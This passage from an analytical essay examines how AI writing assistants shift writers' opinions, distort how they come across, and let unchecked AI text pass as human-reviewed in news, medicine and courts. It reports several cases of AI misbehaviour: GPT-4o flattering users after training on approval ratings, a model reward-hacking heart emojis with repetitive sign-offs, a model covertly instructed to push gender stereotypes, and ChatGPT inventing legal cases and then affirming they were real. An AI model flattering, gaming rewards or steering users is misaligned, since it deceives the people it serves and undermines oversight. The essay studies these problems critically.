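Online participants may not behave like people at work, because they are paid by the task and have little reason to care about the result. The social media experiment partly addresses this concern, since the assistant also affected the slower writers. A laboratory study also partly addresses it. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students at a university in Dhaka write career plans for imaginary graduates whose biographies differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a neutral model, and some used a model with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes.

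The researchers measured the share of sentences that presented the graduate as independent and driven. Among students using the biased model, this share was 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 12 points for students writing alone and 3 points for those using the neutral model. A model's bias can therefore affect what people write even in a supervised lab. The study didn't measure what the students believed afterwards, so the evidence on beliefs still comes from online samples.

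We also don't know how long the change lasts. Participants answered the surveys soon after writing, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. Asking for opinions weeks in advance, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, provides a baseline but doesn't show what people believed a month later. With daily use, a small effect might accumulate, or people might get used to the suggestions and ignore them. Even a brief change matters for oversight, though, because Maria signs her recommendation minutes after writing it, when the effect is presumably strongest.

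People might also have repeated in the survey what they had just written, without believing it. Unrelated questions disguised the purpose of the Williams-Ceci surveys, and only about 14% of participants in the Jakesch experiment guessed that it might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. This makes it less likely that people were trying to please the researchers, but they may still have wanted to be consistent, which is close to one of Williams-Ceci's own explanations. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people who talked with a biased chatbot also changed how they allocated a budget, so the influence can extend beyond opinion questions, at least in chats. Surveying people a month later, when they had forgotten their essays, would better test whether their beliefs had changed.

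Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole shift. Some of the suggestions made reasonable points, and someone who hadn't considered the constitutional case against the death penalty may be right to give it some weight. However, reading the arguments as a list changed people's views less than autocomplete did. In the social media experiment, the assistant also influenced people from the first sentence they wrote, whereas a series of good arguments would probably persuade them gradually.

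The comparison with the list shows that the information in the suggestions can't fully explain the change in belief, but it could still explain much of it. Autocomplete offers an argument when the writer can use it, so people may have thought harder about the same points than they would have when reading a list, which would be a fairly reasonable way to change their minds.

Even if writers change their minds for good reasons, their review of the draft isn't independent of the AI. The social media experiment randomly assigned people to receive arguments for or against, and their opinions shifted toward the side they were given. Each writer may have responded sensibly to the points on the screen, but none of them chose which points appeared. If Maria's assistant offers her six good arguments for testing and none against, she can verify all six and still sign a recommendation she would have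 rejected after hearing both sides.

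## Does text that the writer has edited and approved still convey the writer's view?

AI-drafted text can misrepresent a writer's opinion even after the writer has edited and approved it. This is a separate problem from AI suggestions changing the opinion itself. Maria might believe what she believed a month ago and still sign a recommendation that makes her sound more certain than she is. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report five experiments on this in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. On average, AI text made people seem more extreme and more confident than their own writing did, and the writers left most of the AI text unedited.

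### The same opinion, written twice

In the first experiment, 1,501 people in the UK each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. For each proposition, a model then wrote a paragraph for them from just one of these inputs: the rating, the bullet points or the full paragraph. Each person received one paragraph from Claude Sonnet 4, one from DeepSeek V3 and one from ChatGPT-4o.

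The researchers told writers to edit the AI paragraph "until you feel that it reflects your opinion". The writers then chose which version they would use to explain their opinion to someone, or said they liked both equally.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. When they did, the median similarity between the draft and the edited version was 0.96, where 1 means the texts are identical. That is a change of roughly 4%, or about five words in a 125-word paragraph. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63.0% of cases.

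Unlike Anna's doctor, these writers had their own version to compare the draft with. But they had less reason to fix a poor draft, because they could choose their own paragraph instead.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs, including any edits, without knowing who or what had written them. Around ten readers judged each paragraph on 29 points, such as how confident, angry or educated the writer seemed. Röttger and colleagues define "distortion" as a systematic difference between how a writer comes across to readers in AI-assisted text and in the writer's own text.

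The AI text made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry on 0-to-100 scales. Readers also guessed that the writers had more education and higher incomes.

Bullet points produced a larger shift in extremity than a full paragraph did, and larger even than a rating alone, which left the model to invent every reason. In a later experiment that used only bullet points, the shift was 7.4 points. If it was about the same in the first experiment, where the overall average was 4.5, the shifts for the rating and the full paragraph must have averaged around 3 points. The reason may be that the model can infer from a rating of 65 how strongly to argue, but can't infer this from a list of reasons. If Maria lists three advantages of a test because the form asks for reasons, a model that sees only that list will probably argue strongly for the test.

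A model can change the meaning of a finished text while editing it. Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to revise student essays about self-driving cars, in some cases asking them to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that this would remain so until the country could introduce the cars efficiently. Neither change corrected the grammar, and together they make the student sound surer that America isn't ready now and more hopeful that it will be.

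### Telling the writer, and telling the model

In their second experiment, Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up disclaimer, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. One group read that AI can make writing seem clearer and more relevant, the two effects that earlier writers had minded least. Another read that AI can make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, the two effects that earlier writers had minded most. A third group read about all four effects, and a control group saw no disclaimer.

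None of the disclaimers changed how often people edited or which version they preferred. Each group had 154 to 185 writers with three paragraphs each, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

Warnings about one-sided suggestions had no detectable effect either. Maria would also have to read a paragraph as a stranger would to tell whether it makes her sound extreme, which is hard because she already knows what she thinks, including the doubts the paragraph leaves out.

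In the third experiment, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to fix the problem in the model instead. In one condition, they added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking it not to distort the writer's stance. The added instructions made no reliable difference.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with different models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine models to improve or draft social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Even when the rewrites stayed on the author's side, the models tended to push opinions in a particular direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Software scored the opinions, so the study is weaker evidence of how a writer comes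 across to people. The shift also differed from the one Röttger found, because these posts moved in the same direction whether the author was for or against, while Röttger's writers became more extreme on whichever side they already held.

### Choosing among ten drafts

A third condition in the same experiment did reduce the distortion. The researchers had the model write ten paragraphs and used software to pick one, instead of asking the model for a faithful paragraph.

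The software consisted of two reward models, which Röttger and colleagues trained on the readers' ratings from the first experiment. One used an AI paragraph to predict where readers would place its author between 0 (strongly against) and 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the writer's bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. The software then chose the draft whose predicted distance from the midpoint of 50 was closest to the distance predicted for the writer's own paragraph.

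It penalised drafts more heavily for being too extreme than for being too moderate, multiplying the gap by 0.688 and 0.448 respectively. The researchers based these weights on how many of the earlier writers had objected to each kind of change, so it seems that about 69% objected to seeming more extreme and 45% to seeming more moderate.

Suppose the system predicts that readers would place Maria's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. Three of the ten drafts might look like this:

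| Predicted position of the draft | Distance from 50 | Compared with Maria's own text | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 38 | 18 points more extreme | 12.4 |
| 76 | 26 | 6 points more extreme | 4.1 |
| 62 | 12 | 8 points more moderate | 3.6 |

The system picks the last draft. It is further from Maria's position than the second, but fewer writers mind an error in that direction.

Selecting drafts this way cut the added extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. The method is imprecise for any one writer, because the predictions from the bullet points were off by about nine points on average, more than the distortion the method was meant to remove. But many of those errors cancel out when averaged over hundreds of writers.

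Writers liked the results less, preferring the AI version to their own in 48.8% of cases with the selection, compared with 58.9% without it. Röttger and colleagues think this is because people who seem more extreme to readers also tend to seem more confident, clearer and more knowledgeable, and writers were happy to seem all three. When the selection reduced extremity, it also removed 27% each of the AI's boosts to confidence and clarity, and 17% of its boost to apparent knowledge. It tended to remove more of the boost to a quality when readers' ratings of that quality tracked extremity more closely.

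This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out a simpler one. A model that has to produce several versions at once may write each one a little worse than it would write a single paragraph. The experiment didn't include a condition in which the system picked one of the ten at random, which would have shown how much of the drop came from this effect.

### Approval as a training signal

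A developer that tested these two systems on users and kept the more popular one would have kept the one that added twice as much extremity. This matters because developers can use people's reactions to AI text to train the next model.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, propose training writing assistants on the changes people make to drafts. One of their methods penalizes the model by the edit distance, so a draft that the user doesn't edit gets no penalty. They argue that edits should be of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. In Röttger's first experiment, writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unedited, so this method would give those paragraphs no penalty, although AI paragraphs as a group made their writers seem more extreme and more confident. A second method allows for people who only partly fix a draft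 by treating the edited version as better than the original but not necessarily ideal, but it learns nothing from drafts that nobody edited.

Training a model on edited drafts can also teach it to make unsupported statements. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) estimates that over 45% of edited notes from one AI medical scribe contained information that the model could not have gotten from its inputs, such as a recent lab result. The doctor was probably right to add it, but a model trained on such notes learns to include lab results that are missing from its inputs. In a test with simulated edits, training on all the edits increased unsupported statements, while filtering out such additions first largely avoided the problem.

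Chatbot developers have already had trouble using approval as a signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so the company released it. Within days, it began withdrawing the model because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. The ratings were only one of several changes, and OpenAI thinks the combination caused the problem.

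At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn heart emojis. The model got 28% more of them, but its helpfulness scores fell, and pushing the training too far produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when pleasantries are common. It concludes that such signals are unsuitable for training a model directly and uses them only as an extra score when ranking responses.

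Röttger's selection method avoids part of this problem because its reward models were trained on ratings from readers, who could report how a writer came across, rather than on the writers' approval. But collecting those ratings took thousands of paid readers, and users liked the resulting product less, so a company competing for users has little reason to pay for such ratings.

### Trust and persuasion

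Röttger and colleagues ran the last two experiments in June 2026 to test whether the distortions affect what readers do. Both experiments paired paragraphs that a model had written from people's bullet points in the first experiment with those people's own paragraphs. The researchers left out every pair in which the writer had preferred their own text. They then kept the 200 pairs in which the AI had changed readers' impressions most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

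In the fourth experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, a reader received 20 pence and could give any part of it to the author. The researchers told readers that the author would get triple what they gave and could decide how much to return, so a reader who trusted the author had reason to give more. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58 pence when the AI's distortion was small and 2.49 pence when it was large.

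The researchers fixed the returns in advance, so the game measured how much readers trusted the writers, not whether the writers deserved that trust. But each pair of paragraphs came from the same person, so a difference in character can't explain the extra trust.

The fifth experiment measured persuasion by having nearly 8,000 readers rate their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points when the AI had distorted a lot, but there was no detectable advantage when it had distorted little.

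Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that the effects come specifically from distortion, not from AI help in general. The evidence for that is weak because they measured distortion as the average change across 20 ratings, which include clarity and knowledge as well as extremity. If someone's own paragraph was muddled, a competent AI version would greatly change readers' impressions and would also be more convincing. The high-distortion group may therefore contain many pairs in which the human paragraph was poor. The results do show that the texts that most changed readers' impressions of the writer also had the most influence on readers, which is worrying if those impressions are wrong.

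A shift of a few points on a 100-point scale would hardly matter in one conversation, but Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how small shifts could add up when people influence each other. In the model, everyone repeatedly updates their opinion to a weighted average of their starting opinion and what they read in other people's posts, each of which an AI has altered. Suppose everyone starts at 50 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80, so that a post expressing 50 reads as 53. If people give their starting opinion a weight of 20%, the group eventually settles at about 58.6, nearly three times as far from 50 as the AI moved the first post. The outcome depends heavily on how stubborn people are, because with a weight of 50% the group settles at about 52.7 and there is no amplification. The shift also requires an AI that pushes everyone the same way. An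 AI that makes both sides more extreme could leave the average unchanged.

### Did the AI say it better?

Writers may have approved the AI text because it expressed their views better than they could. Of those who preferred the AI version, 52.1% gave this as a reason, or about a third of all comparisons. Writing clearly about politics is hard, and someone who strongly supports a vaccine mandate may write a flat, hesitant paragraph that leads readers to underestimate how strongly she feels. An AI version that made her seem more extreme would correct that mistake. It would be wrong to call this distortion, since her own paragraph is also an imperfect guide to what she thinks.

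The first experiment tests fairly directly whether the AI text expressed people better, because writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them. If it did, readers' impressions should have come closer to the writers' own answers. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made readers less accurate. The AI text probably did represent some writers better, but that can't be what usually happened.

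The writers' own objections also count against this reading, though less decisively. Most said they were not okay with AI making them seem more extreme, then approved text that on average did so. They may have accepted this in exchange for a clearer paragraph. Or they may not have noticed, because writers can't see the impression they make on readers and can misjudge it even when they sincerely agree with every sentence.

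People can even approve text that contradicts their own views. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When people reread the survey, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. A later study, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that some people register such a swap without saying so. This suggests that people in these experiments were less oblivious than they seemed, but a writer who feels vaguely uneasy about a draft can still approve it. Slight overconfidence in an AI draft should be much harder to spot than a reversed opinion.

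The case for trusting writers' judgement is better on style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until they sounded like themselves. Editing brought the drafts closer to each person's own style, but a software measure still placed them nearer to AI writing. The participants considered the edited texts just as representative of themselves as the ones they had written alone. They may have missed the remaining traces of AI, or the software may have picked up habits that they don't regard as part of their style. A person's own judgement deserves a good deal of weight on whether a text sounds like them, but less on how extreme a stranger will think they are.

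A writer's satisfaction with a text is even weaker evidence that it conveys their view than their approval is. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on the model said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI were with theirs.

Röttger's writers, like most people in the experiments on beliefs, were online participants with little at stake. Maria's colleagues will read her recommendation, so she has more reason to check whether it overstates her case. They also know her, and may discount a tone that doesn't sound like her. The experiments covered only political opinions and only people in the UK, and the distortions could be quite different in a job application or a letter of condolence.

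The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may distort less or differently. But all three produced similar distortions, and the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna, shifted people's opinions even when instructed to preserve them. The direction of the distortion may also depend on the request. Heavy AI use made the essays on money and happiness more neutral, perhaps because many of those writers asked the model an open question, whereas Röttger's models were always told which side to take.

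## Does human approval make AI text look more checked than it is?

Approval can easily make AI text look more checked than it is, because a signed text looks the same whether the signer spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. The worst case is laundering, in which someone passes on largely unexamined AI text under a human name, and the text gets credit for a check that did not happen. Some well-known failures in newsrooms and courts fit this description, but in others someone checked the text and missed the mistake.

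### The laundering argument

The argument has three premises:

1. People release a lot of AI text after barely examining it.
2. A human name on the text, or the absence of an AI label, tells readers that someone checked it.
3. Readers rely on that, by trusting the text more or by checking it less themselves.

If all of these are true, readers trust the text partly because of a check that nobody made.

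Nobody knows how much AI text is sent out without being checked. Edit rates don't show this, because a doctor may read a good note carefully and change nothing. Experiments show that people often miss errors they could have found, but they may have missed them while checking. The claim that human approval makes AI text look more checked than it is remains unproven for AI text in general, though it is convincing when a doctor signs a long note seconds after opening it.

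Readers interpret a name differently depending on the kind of text. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, writes that a doctor's signature on a note means a physician read it, weighed it and stands behind it. Most patients would probably take it that way, and the San Diego software made this explicit by adding a line saying the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the reply. A politician's name on a speech means something else, because most listeners know that politicians employ speechwriters.

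A writer may also be able to vouch for only part of a text published under their name. The media site Mediaite suspended Colby Hall, who wrote its paid newsletter about other newsletters, after the newsletter ran a number of fake quotes. According to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*, Hall used AI in a "limited way" and maintained that the ideas, summaries and editorial judgments were all his own. That may be true, but a subscriber who sees a quotation assumes that someone copied it from the source.

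Sometimes the person who checks an AI-written text isn't the person named on it. Cleveland.com hired a specialist to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). If such an article named only the reporter, readers who assumed that someone had checked it would still be right, as long as the specialist had checked it.

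Readers depend on names and labels because they often can't recognise AI text. Hu and colleagues summarise a survey in which 392 laypeople judged whether a reply to a patient came from a human or an AI. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study that Hu and colleagues cover, patients couldn't tell the difference for 76% of messages.

Learning that AI was involved changes how people feel about a reply, but only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, showing them replies to three invented patient messages of low, medium and high seriousness. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 drafted the others, which two physicians then reviewed and lightly edited. Members preferred the AI-drafted replies at every level of seriousness, whether or not the researchers disclosed the AI's role,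 though disclosure lowered their satisfaction slightly. When asked how they would like to be told, they preferred the shortest statement. The review by Hu and colleagues also includes this survey.

Patients are slightly more satisfied when a doctor doesn't mention the AI, which gives the doctor only a weak motive to pass off its text as their own. But physicians had reviewed every AI draft in the survey, so the survey doesn't show how patients would react to learning that nobody had checked a reply. Patients also preferred a short disclosure, but a short one such as "Drafted with AI" doesn't tell Anna whether her doctor compared the dose with her chart.

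Satisfaction is also different from reliance. Anna might be delighted with a friendly reply that tells her to take methotrexate every day, yet still check it against the label on her tablets. It seems plausible that her doctor's name would make her less likely to check, since readers do act on their impressions of a writer, as they did in Röttger's trust game, but the patient survey did not measure this.

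The damage from laundering also depends on how good the model is. If readers assume that an editor catches more errors than she does, they underestimate how many remain:

*unexpected errors = error rate × (assumed catch rate − actual catch rate)*

Suppose readers assume that the editor catches 90% of serious errors when she catches only 10%. If 5% of drafts have a serious error, readers will underestimate the number of texts that still contain one by 400 in every 10,000. If 0.1% of drafts do, they will underestimate it by eight. Making a very reliable model's work look more checked than it is therefore misleads readers much less about accuracy, though eight lethal doses would still be terrible. But it misleads them just as much about whether a person thought about their case. Anna wants to know what her doctor thinks of the bladder infection, and a correct reply that the doctor never read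 doesn't tell her.

Human approval doesn't launder AI text if someone with the relevant knowledge examined it properly, even if they missed something. It also doesn't if readers don't take the name on the text as a sign of checking, or if they check the text themselves. To judge a particular failure, we need to know who was meant to check the text and what they did.

### Who was meant to check?

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026), a running list of such failures in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that a freelancer used an AI agent to make the reading list for King Features, which supplies ready-made material to newspapers. King Features had a strict policy against using AI to create content. The *Sun-Times* admitted that the section went into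 the paper "without review from our editorial team", and that readers weren't told it came from outside the newspaper.

The freelancer, the supplier and the newspapers could each have looked up the titles. The *Sun-Times* apparently didn't know that AI was involved, so it wasn't trying to deceive anyone. But its editors hadn't checked the list, and readers had good reason to think they had.

McClatchy, which owns the *Sacramento Bee*, uses an AI tool to rewrite reporters' stories for different audiences, and its policy is that the original reporters review the new version. In April 2026, *Bee* reporters reviewed an AI version of a story about sexual assault allegations and missed a sentence that conflated different women's experiences, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The *Bee* later removed the sentence without publishing a correction, which appears to have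 broken company policy. A McClatchy executive gave a milder account, saying that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

On either account, the people who knew the story best had read the new version, so their approval didn't make it look more checked than it was. They were also looking for mistakes they would never have made themselves, a job the tool had created.

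In late 2022, editors at the tech site CNET outlined 77 short articles on personal finance, had an AI tool draft them, and then expanded and edited the drafts. After outsiders found errors in one article, CNET audited them all and, Tobitt reports, issued corrections on 41. Its editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction. Other problems were minor, such as incomplete company names or transposed numbers. The editors had examined and worked on the drafts, but the audit still found problems in more than half the articles they had approved.

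The Daily Beast, a news site, is harder to judge. Its *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* promises that journalists and editors will take part at every step and rigorously fact-check any AI-assisted work before publication. Journalists who commission the work are also meant to check it. But Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that an error got through when the site tried using AI to write 150-word news summaries. The check was weak if a journalist compared the summary with the original story and missed the error, but if a journalist approved it without looking, the site's promise of rigorous fact-checking gave readers false assurance.

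A signature has a more definite meaning in US federal court, where a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and law. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawsuit against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several cases. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited the cases without looking them up. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

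By signing the filing, LoDuca claimed to have made a check that he had not made, which is a very clear example of laundering. The problem soon came out because the airline's lawyers had every reason to look up the cases and couldn't find them. Anna doesn't have the safeguard of an opponent who wants to find mistakes.

Judges have made similar mistakes. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the state law at issue. Wingate later told the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that his office had released an early draft before its usual review. Also in July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling after an intern had used ChatGPT for research. Unlike newspaper readers,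 who can choose how far to trust what they read, the parties to a case have to obey a judge's order until the court changes it.

These cases show how reviews fail but not how often. Suppose one newsroom handles 10,000 AI drafts, of which 100 have a serious error, and its editors catch 99. Another handles 100 drafts with one serious error and misses it. Each newsroom has one public embarrassment, although the first caught 99% of its errors and the second caught none. Counting scandals could make review look worse than it is, because errors that editors catch don't make the news, or better than it is, because errors that no reader notices don't either.

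CNET's audit is more informative because it covered every article, including those no reader had complained about. But it doesn't show what share of errors editors caught, because nobody counted the ones they removed before publication.

### Rules that reward or require review

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives publishers a direct benefit for reviewing AI text. Organisations must label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

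Public interest is broad and includes politics, health, consumer safety and the environment. But the rule doesn't cover private correspondence, even when it is written for professional purposes, or documents that stay inside an organisation. Anna's doctor would not have to label her reply, and Maria would not have to label her recommendation unless her office published it.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts. Cursory approval doesn't count, nor does correcting spelling or grammar, having another AI system review the text, or merely having an editorial policy. For example, a self-published AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if no competent person has reviewed it, but a public safety warning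 doesn't need one if an official has approved it before it goes out.

The exemption also stops applying if AI makes a substantive change after a person has approved the text. An editor who approves an article and then asks a model to tighten it has to review it again. This seems wise, given that Claude Haiku changed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars when it was supposed to correct only the grammar.

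The guidelines don't set a minimum review time, a number of facts to check or a share of errors to catch. They rule out the most careless kinds of approval, but an editor who looks up two of a dozen claims could argue that she has checked the facts. Whether a review qualifies depends on how people carried it out, so a mistake wouldn't by itself show that a publisher had lost the exemption. If the *Sacramento Bee* were in Europe and its reporters had properly checked the rewritten story, the paper could have published it without a label. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects enforcement and future court rulings to clarify the rules.

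It may be difficult to prove that a review took place. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way for organisations to show that they comply. Established media companies that sign it can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must name the person with editorial responsibility and describe the staff and measures they use for review, but they don't have to document the review of individual texts. A company could therefore have a good policy and a named editor but no record of whether anyone read a particular article.

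A regulator who doubted that article could question the editor or ask for software logs. Requiring a record of every review would burden small publishers and might not help much, since people can tick a box without reading. But under the present code, the paperwork mainly shows that an organisation planned to review its texts. If regulators can establish that a review didn't happen, the fines are large enough to matter. Garina reports that they can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

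The exemption also gives the absence of a label a new meaning. When an EU publisher runs an unlabelled article about a town council, readers should now be able to assume that either nobody used AI to write it or a person has reviewed it. If publishers obey the rule, readers have more reason to trust unlabelled articles than they did a year ago. But if some publishers skip both the review and the label on AI-written articles, readers who know the rule will be more badly misled than those who don't.

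The part of the Act that mentions automation bias, Article 14, covers high-risk AI systems and does not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law postponing the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 14 will start to apply in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others.

Article 14 will then require that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. It also points to difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. An inspector would find it harder to confirm that a tired reviewer has automation bias in mind than that a manual mentions it. Awareness may not be enough either, since warnings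 made no detectable difference in the experiments with one-sided suggestions.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) covers ambient scribes, which use AI to draft medical notes. Bala quotes its central point, that responsibility for the quality and accuracy of what a scribe adds to the record "remains with the clinician". The guidance also warns that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept a scribe's output as accurate and complete.

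The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) makes clinicians responsible for telling patients about AI in their care, and advises them to be ready to explain that they review its output. This openness is good, but it also turns a vague impression that someone checks the notes into a definite claim. Patients who hear that their doctor reviews every note have more reason to rely on the record, and to feel deceived if the doctor signs it unread. Making doctors responsible also doesn't settle how much they must check, or who should give them time to do it.

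### Is it fair to blame the person who signs?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the companies behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

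In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green argues that these policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm that depends on it.

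A person editing a draft has more control than Elish's operators did. A pilot may have only seconds to understand what an aircraft is doing, but an editor can delete every word and start again. It would be odd to call LoDuca a crumple zone, because he could have looked up the cases before signing and had a professional duty to do so.

The criticism is stronger when someone else controls how much time the reviewer has. Suppose a hospital introduces an AI scribe that saves each doctor an hour a day, and the hospital fills that hour with more appointments. The doctor is then blamed for errors she no longer has time to find, while the hospital benefits from the faster notes. Bala, who writes for a company that sells billing services to medical practices, makes the same point about schedules that only work if the AI got it right. Blaming the doctor would be fairer if she could refuse the extra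 patients, or if the hospital were also held responsible for the schedule.

Defenders of named responsibility reply that a person whose name is on a text has a reason to take care. This must be true to some extent, and it is a good argument for naming someone. But fear of blame can improve checking only when people have the time and information to check, and the fear is weaker when errors are rarely discovered. A lawyer knows that an opponent will read the filing, while a doctor may never hear about a mistake in a note that nobody opens again.

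A named person can also correct the record, and a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to contact. *The New York Times* published a correction after attributing to a Canadian politician a remark that was an AI-generated summary of the politician's views. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the newspaper told readers that the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. But people don't always correct mistakes openly. The *Sacramento Bee* removed its sentence without telling readers, and the lawyers in *Mata* stood by the invented cases after the court asked for copies. Castel wrote that the case would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly.

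Defenders add that judges have long signed opinions their clerks drafted, and politicians have long delivered speeches by professional writers. We don't usually call this laundering, and it would be strange to object to the same practice only because a model wrote the draft.

The comparison with clerks is fair in one respect, since a judge can't repeat all of a clerk's research. But the judge has reasons to trust a good clerk that don't apply to a model. The clerk has a career to protect and can explain where a doubtful citation came from. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its cases was real, it replied that it was. Wingate's order also shows that AI can undermine a judge's reasons for trusting a clerk, because the clerk's draft may in fact be Perplexity's.

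The comparison with speechwriters fits some texts better than others. A politician who promises a tax cut in a speech has made that promise, whoever wrote the speech. Similarly, if Maria signs a recommendation to keep the test, it becomes hers, and people can reasonably ask her to defend it. A signature can create that kind of commitment even if nobody has checked the facts. But for the methotrexate reply, Anna needs her doctor to have looked at the chart, because a signature doesn't correct a wrong dose.

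Defenders are therefore right that a person can be answerable for words she didn't write or even read, but that doesn't make the text more reliable or mean that she alone should answer for it. A San Diego doctor who sends a draft unread is responsible for it, but whoever made "reviewed and edited" the default wording is also responsible for what that wording leads patients to believe.

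## Which changes to the editing process catch more errors?

Editors will probably catch more errors if they already know the facts or can look them up in seconds, and if they form their own view before reading the draft. Prompting people to think harder has had mixed results, and an editor can meet a minimum-edit requirement without correcting any errors. Researchers have mostly tested these changes on advice rather than drafts, so the case for them depends partly on how well the results apply to drafts.

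### Choose an editor who knows the facts

The simplest way to give an editor knowledge from outside the draft is to pick someone who already has it. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what their checks cost. At VG, the country's largest newspaper, a model proposes headlines, search terms and other items for about 200 new articles a day, and a journalist checks them. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, reporters write the stories themselves. AI then writes a short version of each story, and the reporter who wrote the original checks it.

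The paper's development editor estimates that this check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing the summary by hand takes three to five minutes. About one AI summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it missed the main point. An editor's second check adds a minute or two, so in the slowest cases the two checks take about as long as writing the summary by hand.

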